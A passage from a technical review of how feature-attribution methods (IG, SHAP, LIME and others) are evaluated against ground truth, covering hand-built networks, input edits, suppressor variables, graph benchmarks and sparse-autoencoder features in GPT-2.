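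For interacting features, the benchmark uses the opposite order. Suppose a credit model multiplies a salary of 2 by 3 if the client is old and by 1 otherwise. For an old client, the benchmark sets the age group first, which has no effect while the salary is zero, and then attributes all 6 points to the salary. Shapley values attribute 4 to the salary and 2 to the age group. The error measured for Shapley values in that row therefore comes from the benchmark's choice of order and does not show whether they describe the network correctly.

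The test for zeros that matter has a similar flaw. Lee and colleagues motivate it with a heart rate of 0, which should receive credit because it means the heart has stopped. But they define the correct attribution as the change in output when a feature is set to zero, which is 0 for a feature that is already zero. IG with a zero baseline can therefore get a perfect result while giving the heart rate no credit, which is the failure the test was meant to detect.

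The tests are more convincing for finding programming errors. In one of them, some features raise the scores of all classes equally, so they can't affect the probabilities. The Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

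The collection also includes image and text tests, but these use trained models. In the text test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They measured the attribution to that word relative to the positive attribution to all the others. On the version with the stronger training, removing one token at a time scored 1.000, while IG with a blank-token baseline scored 0.040. The researchers suggest that IG scored low because it follows a straight line between token embeddings. But the comparison favours removal, because they planted a word whose removal changes the reply. The stronger training also damaged the model, which solved only 8 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50 per cent for the milder version.

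### How far hand-built networks resemble trained ones

We know exactly what a hand-built network computes, but it is less realistic than a trained one. Zhang and colleagues matched the general layout of an image classifier, and one of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network. This can affect the results. With cancelling features, IG's error was almost three times as high on the hand-built network as on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero.

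The difference can also make a method look better than it is. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that turns simple programs into transformers, the kind of network behind language models, so that even the internal variables are known. The tool puts each variable in a separate part of the network's activations, and an interpretability method could succeed by exploiting this separation. The paper therefore recommends treating such tests as a minimum bar. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that failing their tests refutes the claim that a method works on every network of that type, but passing doesn't establish it.

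Even a realistic test can favour some methods because of the kind of answer planted in it. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) examines this for language models by varying whether the test sentences resemble the training data and whether the known answer concerns grammar or meaning.

Planted features and hand-built networks can help rule out faulty methods and baselines, but explaining a particular trained model still requires evidence from that model. One way to get it is to edit the model's inputs and measure the effect, as the FunnyBirds benchmark does by removing parts of artificial birds. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines a feature's importance by intervening on it.

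## Ground truth from editing the inputs of a trained model

To find out how much a trained model relies on one part of an input, we can change that part, leave the rest alone and run the model again. The edit effect of part j is the difference in output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } j \text{ changed})$$

A part of the input can be one feature, such as an applicant's income, or a group of features, such as the pixels of a bird's beak. If a model gives a species a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.6 after the beak is removed, the beak's edit effect is 0.3. Planted features require training a new model, but anyone can measure edit effects on the model they want to explain.

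Evaluators have to measure these effects because the data show only which features a model could use, as the benchmarks with duplicated features demonstrated. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* separates the features responsible for the true label from those that influence the model's prediction, and bases its ground truth on the latter, even if the model relies on a misleading clue. Evaluators can also measure edit effects in models that are often wrong, because each measurement takes two runs of the model and no label.

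The hard part is making the edit. As the deletion tests showed, blacking out part of a photograph also creates an off-distribution input.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, avoids this problem with computer-generated birds. It has 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images. The researchers remove a tail by replacing its pixels with the background behind it, so no grey patch remains.

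A bird without a tail would still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so the training set includes birds with one or more parts missing. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns a bird into a different species. If it did, an edit could remove evidence for one species while supplying perfect evidence for another, and the change in output would combine both effects.

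The definition of a species doesn't show which parts the network uses. If only one species has a hooked yellow beak, a network can recognise that species from the beak alone, and removing the tail may not change the network's output.

This design requires control over training. If an existing model was trained only on complete birds, the same edits give it unfamiliar inputs. Retraining would fix that but change the model being explained.

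### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into silhouettes, with pixels of 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. Species that differed only in colour became identical, so 47 species remained. Removing a part from a silhouette sets that part's pixels to 0.

To make time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the bird's centre, producing up to 1,251 numbers per series. To edit a series, they removed a part from the picture and traced the outline again, still measuring from the original centre. Removing a wing can change the length of the outline and shift every point traced after it, so the edit can affect more of the series than the wing's own points.

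Their table has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and an edit lowers one feature by one step.

They tested nine attribution methods, but only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds of data. RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, T-SHAP estimates Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE fits a simple model to generated inputs near the one it explains. The scores below measure how closely an attribution's distribution of importance over the input matches that of the edit effects. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

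| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| IG from zero | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The silhouette scores don't establish a ranking, because the differences between methods are small and IG's score has a standard deviation of 0.43 across images. A second measure, on which 0.5 is chance, reverses the order, with 0.932 for LIME and 0.510 for IG. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP started from a segmentation that separates the bird from the background. This helps them find the bird, but not the parts that matter.

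The zero baseline suits the silhouettes because removing a part also sets its pixels to zero, so IG's low score probably has another cause. The answer key gives every pixel in a wing the same importance, but IG may concentrate its attributions along the wing's edge. Adding up the attributions within each part before comparing them with the answer key would show whether IG's total for the wing is right.

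KernelSHAP's near-zero score on time series may come from treating each of the 1,251 points as a separate feature. The researchers also suspect that the score suffered because they used a small set of references to keep the computation manageable.

#### Why the gradient wins on the table

The plain gradient gets a near-perfect score in the table almost entirely because the edit is so small. When a feature moves by only 0.01, the output changes by about 0.01 times the gradient. The comparison measures only how importance is distributed across features, so the factor of 0.01 drops out and the gradient is compared with a close approximation of itself.

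IG from zero measures a much larger change. In this dataset, a row is positive if the following sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

Suppose a model outputs this sum, and the input is (1, 0.2, 0.5).

| Feature | Value | Edit effect of one step down | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.50 |
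| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.0037 | 0.08 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.09 |

The first feature supplies three-quarters of the output, yet lowering it by one step has almost no effect, because the sine curve is flat at its top. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. IG's 0.642 is at least partly due to this difference rather than to a fault in IG.

In the edit used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the row with one feature lowered by 0.01 is itself a baseline, and choosing it decided which method would win. They nevertheless list needing no external baseline value as an advantage of the edit.

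### Edits written by people

Researchers can't render a review without its complaint about the service, so they often ask people to write clean edits of text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this for CEBaB, a collection of short restaurant reviews published in 2022. Writers changed what a review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambience or noise) and left the rest as it was. For example, a writer might turn "The pasta was superb but the waiter ignored us" into "The pasta was superb and the waiter looked after us".

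Running a model that predicts star ratings on both versions of a review gives the effect of the service on its prediction. People other than the writers rated each aspect of the reviews, and these ratings can be used to check whether an edit to the service also made the food sound better.

The edit effect here is measured for an aspect of the meal, such as the service, but attribution methods score words, so someone has to decide which words are about the service and add up their scores. Using the edited review as the baseline for IG would make the test uninformative, because by completeness the scores would add up to the edit effect however badly IG divided the credit among the words. A method can fail the test only if it has to predict the effect without the edited review.

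### Edits that change more than intended

The same fact can be worded in many ways, and a model may react to the wording as well as to the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they kept the gender and reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent.

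Without the second experiment, the first would look like strong evidence of sensitivity to gender. Yang and colleagues describe every text edit as a compound treatment because it changes both the intended property and the words that express it. They recommend comparing each edit with a control paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens. The share matters because, on one medical decision, paraphrases that changed 5 per cent of the tokens altered 6 per cent of a small Llama model's answers, while those that changed 60 per cent altered 14 per cent.

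They then revisited an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no decisions about care and four kinds of edit: swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions of doubt and adding colourful language. With two Llama models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests comparing the edits with the paraphrases. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

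Running the unchanged prompt several times is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 had effects larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no clearer than the effect of a paraphrase.

The procedure can detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's. Negative results are harder to interpret because a sample of 100 descriptions is small, and if a paraphrase accidentally alters the meaning, the edit being tested needs a larger effect to be detected.

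Counting changed answers also hides effects that consistently push in one direction. On short biographies, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The shift was still statistically unmistakable, because averaging over thousands of texts cancels random reactions to wording but not a consistent push. Signed changes in the model's score are therefore more useful as ground truth than counts of changed answers.

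Replacing "he" with "she" has an exact effect on the output, and we can compare a token's attribution with that effect directly, without a control. We need a control to claim that the patient's gender, rather than these particular words, caused the change.

#### Images and the traces of editing tools

A generative model can edit photographs realistically, but its edits may leave traces. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and wanted to test heatmaps of its decisions. They decided against repainting a highlighted region with a diffusion model to see whether the detector's score fell, because the repainting would add the trace that the detector looks for. A correct heatmap would then seem to fail the test, as in the example of the husky's snow.

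Kuturin and colleagues gave this as a reason for avoiding the method but did not measure the effect. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) measured a similar effect in detectors trained to recognise edited photographs. The study used five versions of each of 630 edits, all processed with the same resampling and compression. The fine-tuned detectors responded mainly to a trace the editing tool had left over the whole image, rather than to the edited content.

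Editing tools also change pixels outside the requested region. Kuturin and colleagues compared 368 edited photographs with the originals. For the typical photograph edited with a GPT image model, 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the requested region, compared with 1.14 per cent for Flux and 0.19 per cent for Bria. The difference may come partly from the task, because the GPT model inserted new objects while the other two filled in marked regions. In 37 photographs, more of the change lay outside the region than inside.

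The way an image is saved can change the detector's output more than the edit does. An early version of the detector had learned to rely on compression. When the researchers saved the same photograph in eight ways, the detector's estimate of the probability that it was fake typically varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. An evaluator who stored the originals in one format and the edited copies in another would have measured mostly the effect of the format. The final version was much steadier, but a third of the photographs still crossed its decision threshold when saved in at least one of the eight ways.

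Cruder replacements need no generator, but they aren't neutral either. On the early detector, heatmaps that score whole regions looked worse than random when the test blurred the deleted regions and better than random when it filled them with the mean colour. Neither difference from random was statistically clear.

A good control for images is to run the editing tool without requesting an edit, save both results the same way, and compare the edited image with this control instead of the original. Any trace present in both then tends to cancel. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a method for explaining deepfake detectors, includes such a check. Its generator reconstructs a face, then steers it towards the opposite verdict. Reconstruction alone never changed the detector's verdict, so the steering caused the changes. The detector's score could still have moved without crossing the threshold, and an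 evaluator who needs the size of an effect should report that movement too. When an unedited original exists, pasting its pixels back over the edited region is cleaner still because it adds no new generated content.

### When neither feature matters alone

A perfectly clean edit can still disagree with a correct attribution. Suppose a model recognises a species from its beak or its tail, and either is enough:

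$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Each feature is 1 when its part is present and 0 when it is missing. For a complete bird, (1, 1), the output is 1. Removing only the beak or only the tail leaves the output at 1, so both edit effects are 0. Removing both parts lowers the output to 0.

IG from a zero baseline follows the points (α, α). The gradient for x₁ there is 1 − α, which averages 1/2, so the beak gets 1/2. By symmetry, the tail also gets 1/2. The Shapley values are the same, because whichever part is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

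The edit effects correctly show that the prediction would stay the same if either part alone were removed, and IG correctly attributes the whole output to the two parts together. The table compares this model with two others for the same bird.

| Model | Removing the beak | Removing the tail | Removing both | IG for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
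| The parts add up: x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both parts are needed: x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

IG gives the same scores in the top and bottom rows, although each part is redundant in one model and necessary in the other. Single edits distinguish those two models, but not a redundant part from one the model doesn't use, since both have an effect of 0. All three models have the form ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂, for which the beak's edit effect is a + c and its IG score is a + c/2. The difference is c/2, half the interaction coefficient, so the two measures agree only when the parts contribute independently.

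A benchmark that compares IG with single removals therefore counts every interaction as an error. FunnyBirds allows a fairer comparison because its birds have only five parts, which makes 32 combinations of present and missing parts, and the network has trained on incomplete birds. Running the network on all 32 versions of a bird gives exact Shapley values for the parts, which are a suitable target for methods that divide up the whole output. Single removals remain the right target for a user who wants to know whether the prediction depends on the beak.

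### What the impossibility theorem says

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the effect of one kind of edit, a small change to a feature. An example is whether the model's output rises or falls when an applicant's income increases slightly.

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose a model predicts the chance of repayment from income alone, and its prediction is 0.5 for an applicant who earns €50,000 and 0.2 at the baseline of zero income. By completeness, income scores 0.3. The prediction could still be rising at €50,000, or it could have peaked at €40,000 and be falling. Income scores 0.3 in both cases because the score depends only on the predictions at the two endpoints.

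Now take any rule that guesses "rising" or "falling" from the score. It must treat both models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. In the language of medical tests, with sensitivity and specificity as the worst-case chances of recognising each kind of model,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

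Tossing a coin instead of using the scores also gives a sum of 1. Linearity extends the one-feature argument to models with many features. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity makes each feature's score depend only on that feature's own function.

Two common inferences are therefore not always valid. A positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. The clinical-trial researchers mentioned at the start relied on the second inference.

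#### The assumptions

The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around its current value, and a baseline that at least sometimes falls outside the range of changes being considered. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, so for linear models the scores still reveal the direction of the effect.

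Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also covers only methods that are both complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it answers the question perfectly when the change is small enough. For larger changes it can fail, as it does in the saturating model.

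The distance to the baseline matters even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions such as f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where the slope is 2a − 1 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline of −0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1.8, which has the wrong sign when a lies between 0.5 and 5, or in about 31 per cent of draws. With a baseline of 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2, which has the wrong sign in only about 2 per cent. Under their proposition, the error rate is above 25 per cent whenever the baseline's average square lies between 1/2 and 1. The baseline of 0.8 meets that condition but has a much lower error rate, so the proposition must need a further condition, such as a baseline distribution centred on zero.

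#### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem is about the worst model in a large family, and training may rarely produce such models. However, IG and SHAP performed close to chance in experiments on trained networks, which considerably weakens this objection.

A better defence is that IG was not meant to measure small changes. In the loan example, its score of 0.3 equals the effect of setting income to zero. But when several features interact, even the effect of resetting one to its baseline can differ from that feature's score, as in the beak and tail example.

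Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. If a rejected applicant asks about income, 20 runs with different incomes can show how income affects the model's decision, without any attribution. A photograph has too many pixels and combinations of pixels to test them all, so an attribution can be used to choose which regions to edit, and the edits can then test whether those regions affect the output.

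## Whether the ground truth matches what the model represents

Edits to an input show which features change a trained model's output. But someone who says that a feature "matters" may be making any of three claims:

- The feature predicts the label in the data. For example, patients with high blood pressure have a certain disease more often than other patients.
- The model's output depends on the feature. Changing the blood pressure column and nothing else changes the prediction.
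- The model represents the feature as a distinct variable. Some activation or direction inside the network carries the blood pressure, and later layers use it.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false, so the ground truth for one can be wrong for another. In the earlier example of a copied feature, the copy predicted the label perfectly, but a model could ignore it.

### Features that help without predicting the label

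In the reverse case, a suppressor variable carries no information about the label on its own, but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to detect an unusual reading.

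Suppose z is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and a is 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. Half of each age group is sick. Blood pressure, measured from the average, is z + a. A model that outputs pressure minus age recovers z exactly. The table gives its IG scores, with the average patient (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Patient | Pressure | Age | Output | Score for pressure | Score for age |
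|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, sick | 2 | 1 | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Older, healthy | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Younger, sick | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Younger, healthy | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Age alone predicts the disease with 50 per cent accuracy. Pressure alone gives 75 per cent, because half of the patients have an average reading, which doesn't show whether they are sick. With both features, the model is always right. For the younger sick patient, the attribution goes entirely to age. This makes sense because an average reading is high for someone so young, though it would look wrong to a doctor who knows that the disease has nothing to do with age.

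The example has the same form as the simplest one from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They also study a more realistic version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is that correlation, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor, the weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

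$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the feature that carries all the information about the class. Using the suppressor raises accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large, which happens when s₂ is tiny. But IG multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is then tiny too. With the mean as the baseline, a typical IG score for the suppressor is c × s₁ × w₁, regardless of s₂.

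Most attribution methods credit suppressors. Haufe and colleagues' list of such methods includes plain gradients, IG, LIME, SHAP, and SHAP with conditional replacement, which its supporters call true to the data. For the younger sick patient, conditional replacement gives pressure and age 1/2 each, because neither determines the diagnosis alone. Deletion tests give results consistent with these methods. Dropping age from the formula raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a deletion test counts the credit for age as correct.

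### Whether suppressors deserve credit

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this rule, attributing any importance to age is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues defend the rule by describing what people do with attributions. A doctor who sees age highlighted may reject a model that is perfectly accurate. A regulator who sees a high score for sex in a hiring model may conclude that the model uses sex as evidence about work performance, when it may only be removing sex-related variation from another feature. In the blood pressure example, the model predicts disease equally often in both age groups because it subtracts age.

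*Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about images. A watermark that acts purely as a suppressor may get a high score because it is useful to the model, but this isn't the shortcut learning that people usually suspect when a heatmap highlights a watermark.

By contrast, *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, because features can together carry information that none carries alone. For example, suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, neither is associated with the lamp being on, yet together they determine whether it is. Under the association rule, neither switch could get any credit.

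*cc-Shapley* also explains why a suppressor is useful. Disease and age both influence blood pressure, which makes it a collider. Knowing the value of a collider creates an association between its causes. Among patients with average pressure, all the younger ones are sick and all the older ones are healthy, so age perfectly predicts disease once we know the pressure.

Haufe and colleagues call the association rule necessary for the purposes they discuss, which include diagnosing and correcting models. But they concede that a developer may want to find every feature the model uses, so as to remove the unused ones. The rule fails for that purpose, because a developer who followed it would remove age and reduce the model's accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent.

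Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing a feature". If the younger sick patient really grew older, their blood pressure would rise by the same amount and the model's output would stay at 1. If we edit only the age column, the output falls from 1 to −1. Haufe and colleagues stress the first kind of change when they say that the model is invariant to the suppressor. The edit effect measures the second kind, which is the right test of how the model uses its inputs.

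So a suppressor belongs in an explanation of the model's output but not in a list of features that predict the disease. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), uses the association rule as its ground truth, and many popular methods do badly on it. Those results are good evidence that we can't use the methods' scores to draw conclusions about the label, but not that the methods misdescribe the model.

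*Null importance* (2026) separates the ground truth from what the model represents in a benchmark. It runs IG and other methods on ten artificial datasets with 18 features each, 12 of them pure noise, and scores the same results against several definitions of an unimportant feature. In one dataset, the features form causal chains, and the later features make the earlier ones redundant for a model that has all of them.

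For a real model, a simple check is to compare each feature's attribution to its association with the label. A high attribution with almost no association suggests that the feature is a suppressor or part of an interaction like that of the two switches. Wilming and colleagues also describe the Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood pressure example, Pattern gives pressure 1 and age 0, so the suppressor gets no false credit. But in the earlier loan model, Pattern would give property tax the same score as home ownership, even though the model never used the tax column, because covariance measures how features vary with the output in the data rather than which features the model uses.

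### Graph networks that skip the planted structure

With planted features, the designer knows which feature predicts the label but can only hope that the model uses it. Tests on graph networks show how often the model does not. These networks take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A common benchmark attaches a small structure, called a motif, to a random graph. The label depends on whether the motif is a house (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes, and the correct attribution is supposed to be the motif.

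Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identify pitfalls in using such tasks to test attributions, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises. A network may need only part of the motif, such as the roof of the house, in which case an attribution to the whole house would be wrong. The network may also perform poorly, so that a bad score reflects the network and not the attribution method. Sometimes a trivial rule, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, matches the ground truth without describing the network.

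A network may also have a default answer. If it outputs "ring" unless it finds a house, it never needs to detect a ring. *DT+GNN* (2022), a graph network built from decision trees to make its rules readable, learned this kind of default. The paper concludes that nothing in the input should then count as important for a ring.

That conclusion depends on the baseline. Adding one edge across a ring of five nodes turns it into a house. If that house is the baseline, the missing edge fully accounts for the ring getting a different answer. There is nothing to explain only if the baseline also gets the default answer.

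*DT+GNN* finds a simpler mistake in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that researchers label by whether they cause mutations. Earlier studies treated a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms as the correct explanation, but every molecule in the dataset contains that group.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found an unintended rule that solves three of four popular benchmarks. One class of graph contains a house, with six edges, and the other a ring, with five. In a graph of 25 nodes, the extra edge raises the average number of neighbours per node from 2 to 2.08, so a network can tell the classes apart by counting edges anywhere in the graph. All three kinds of network they trained (GESN, GIN and GC) classified every graph correctly.

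They then compared the attributions with two answer keys. One was the planted motif, and the other was the nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up. The table shows AUROC scores for houses and rings. AUROC is the probability that a relevant node ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CAM is a method that adds up each node's contribution to the output.

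| Network | IG, planted motif | IG, well-connected nodes | CAM, planted motif | CAM, well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

IG probably works on both GIN and GESN, and GESN probably learned to count edges. An evaluator who used the planted motif as ground truth would instead conclude that IG works well on GIN and poorly on GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues say that GC learned the intended rule, but on this benchmark both methods match the edge-counting rule better.

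The evidence is weaker on the other two affected benchmarks. There, IG matched the well-connected nodes almost perfectly for all three networks, even where CAM suggested that the network relied on the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that IG favours well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no other information. If so, IG's result partly reflects the method rather than the network, and it is circular to use attributions to choose the ground truth for testing attributions. A better test would be to add an edge to a ring graph, far from the ring, which gives the graph the same average as a house graph. If the network then predicts "house", it is relying on the number of edges.

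*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) likewise warns against scoring explanation methods against a structure designated as the ground truth if the network doesn't use it. The problem isn't specific to graphs, since the trained network in AttributionLab classified images correctly without relying on every planted object.

### Two networks that no input edit can tell apart

Edits can establish what a model's output depends on, but not which variables the model computes along the way. Suppose two networks both multiply two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Network A holds x₁ and x₂ in two units and multiplies them. Network B holds their sum and difference instead, squares each, and combines the squares:

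$$s = x_1 + x_2,\qquad d = x_1 - x_2,\qquad \frac{s^2-d^2}{4} = x_1x_2$$

For the input (2, 3), both networks output 6. IG from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 3 in both networks, as implementation invariance requires. In network B, we can also apply IG to the internal variables s = 5 and d = −1, which get scores of 25/4 = 6.25 and −1/4 = −0.25. These scores also add up to 6, but they split it into one large contribution and a small correction instead of two equal contributions.

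Both networks compute the same function, so every edit to the inputs has the same effect in both. Even if we measured the output for every possible pair of numbers, we couldn't tell which network we had. The scores of 3 and 3 are correct for the inputs, but they aren't evidence that the network stores x₁ and x₂ separately.

### Minimal pairs and the features inside GPT-2

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are meant to be the variables that a language model represents. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions can find the features that a known edit changes. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features for its seventh layer.

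The attributions explain a probe, a small classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained to predict from the SAE features whether a film review is positive. For their linear probe, which was 76 per cent accurate, IG and SHAP give identical scores. The baseline was the average over 100 training sentences. A zero baseline would give a score of zero to every SAE feature that is zero, which is about 87 per cent of them in a typical case.

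They then made 100 minimal pairs of two kinds. For removals, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deleted that word. For insertions, they took sentences with no such word and added a clause such as "it was wonderful". Before testing any attribution, they checked that GPT-2 reacted to the edit by measuring the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. This difference should fall when a sentence loses a positive word and rise when it gains one.

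Xie and Al-Moubayed treated the features whose activity changed between the two sentences as right answers and randomly chosen features as wrong ones. They also switched off each feature in the edited sentence, measured how much of the edit's effect it had contributed, and correlated these measurements with the attributions.

| Measurement | Removals | Insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs where GPT-2's output moved as expected | 0.770 | 0.700 |
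| AUROC, SHAP for the sentence itself | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, probe weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Correlation with measured effects, SHAP for the sentence itself | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Correlation with measured effects, SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Correlation with measured effects, probe weights | −0.099 | 0.167 |

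The output moved the wrong way in 23 per cent of removals and 30 per cent of insertions (first row). We know how those edits changed the meaning of the sentences, but GPT-2 did not respond as a reader would, which limits what we can conclude from the other rows.

For removals, the attributions found the changed features no better than chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out. For insertions, the attributions did much better, but a single ranking averaged over 2,000 sentences did exactly as well as one computed for each sentence. This result therefore doesn't show that SHAP located the change in a particular sentence. The design may have helped, since every insertion has nearly the same wording and puts the sentiment word right before the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the activations.

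#### How the unedited twin inflates the score

Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately avoided using the unedited sentence as the baseline, as is done with counterfactual baselines for medical scans, because it inflates the AUROC. Unchanged features have the same values in both sentences, so they all score exactly zero. In a linear probe, a changed feature gets a nonzero score as long as its weight isn't zero. Ranking features by the size of their scores therefore separates changed features from unchanged ones almost perfectly, even if the weights are random. The unedited sentence is still a good baseline for dividing the change in the probe's output among the features that changed, but it can't be used to test whether attributions find those features.

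The test also avoids the opposite error, which would have been to use the features with the highest average SHAP scores as the wrong answers. Ranking features by average SHAP score would then have had an AUROC near zero by construction.

#### Agreement between methods and agreement with effects

In a separate experiment on ordinary sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased the activity of 116 features one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's output. They also trained a second probe with a hidden layer, so that IG and SHAP could differ. The rankings from IG, SHAP and the gradient times the difference from the baseline correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The signs of the scores didn't predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is accurate for the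 language model.

Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than averaged scores did, even when the researchers compared only features active in the sentence. But their correlations were just 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes. Most of the gap arose because the correlations for the averaged scores were negative, at −0.31 and −0.44.

The correlations could be low even if IG and SHAP explain the probes well, because the attributions describe a probe while the measured effects come from GPT-2, and the two may use different features. For example, a probe could give weight to a suppressor that cancels noise in another SAE feature, even if GPT-2 never combines those features. One could test this by editing the same features and measuring the probe's output as well. The study also covers only one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task, and the researchers leave open whether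 the results hold elsewhere.

### Swapping internal states between inputs

A stronger test of what a model represents is to change the proposed variable itself. An interchange intervention does this through activation patching, which copies the activation thought to hold the variable from a run on one input into a run on another. If the activation does hold the variable, the output should match what we would get by changing only that variable in the calculation, so we can predict the specific output before running the test.

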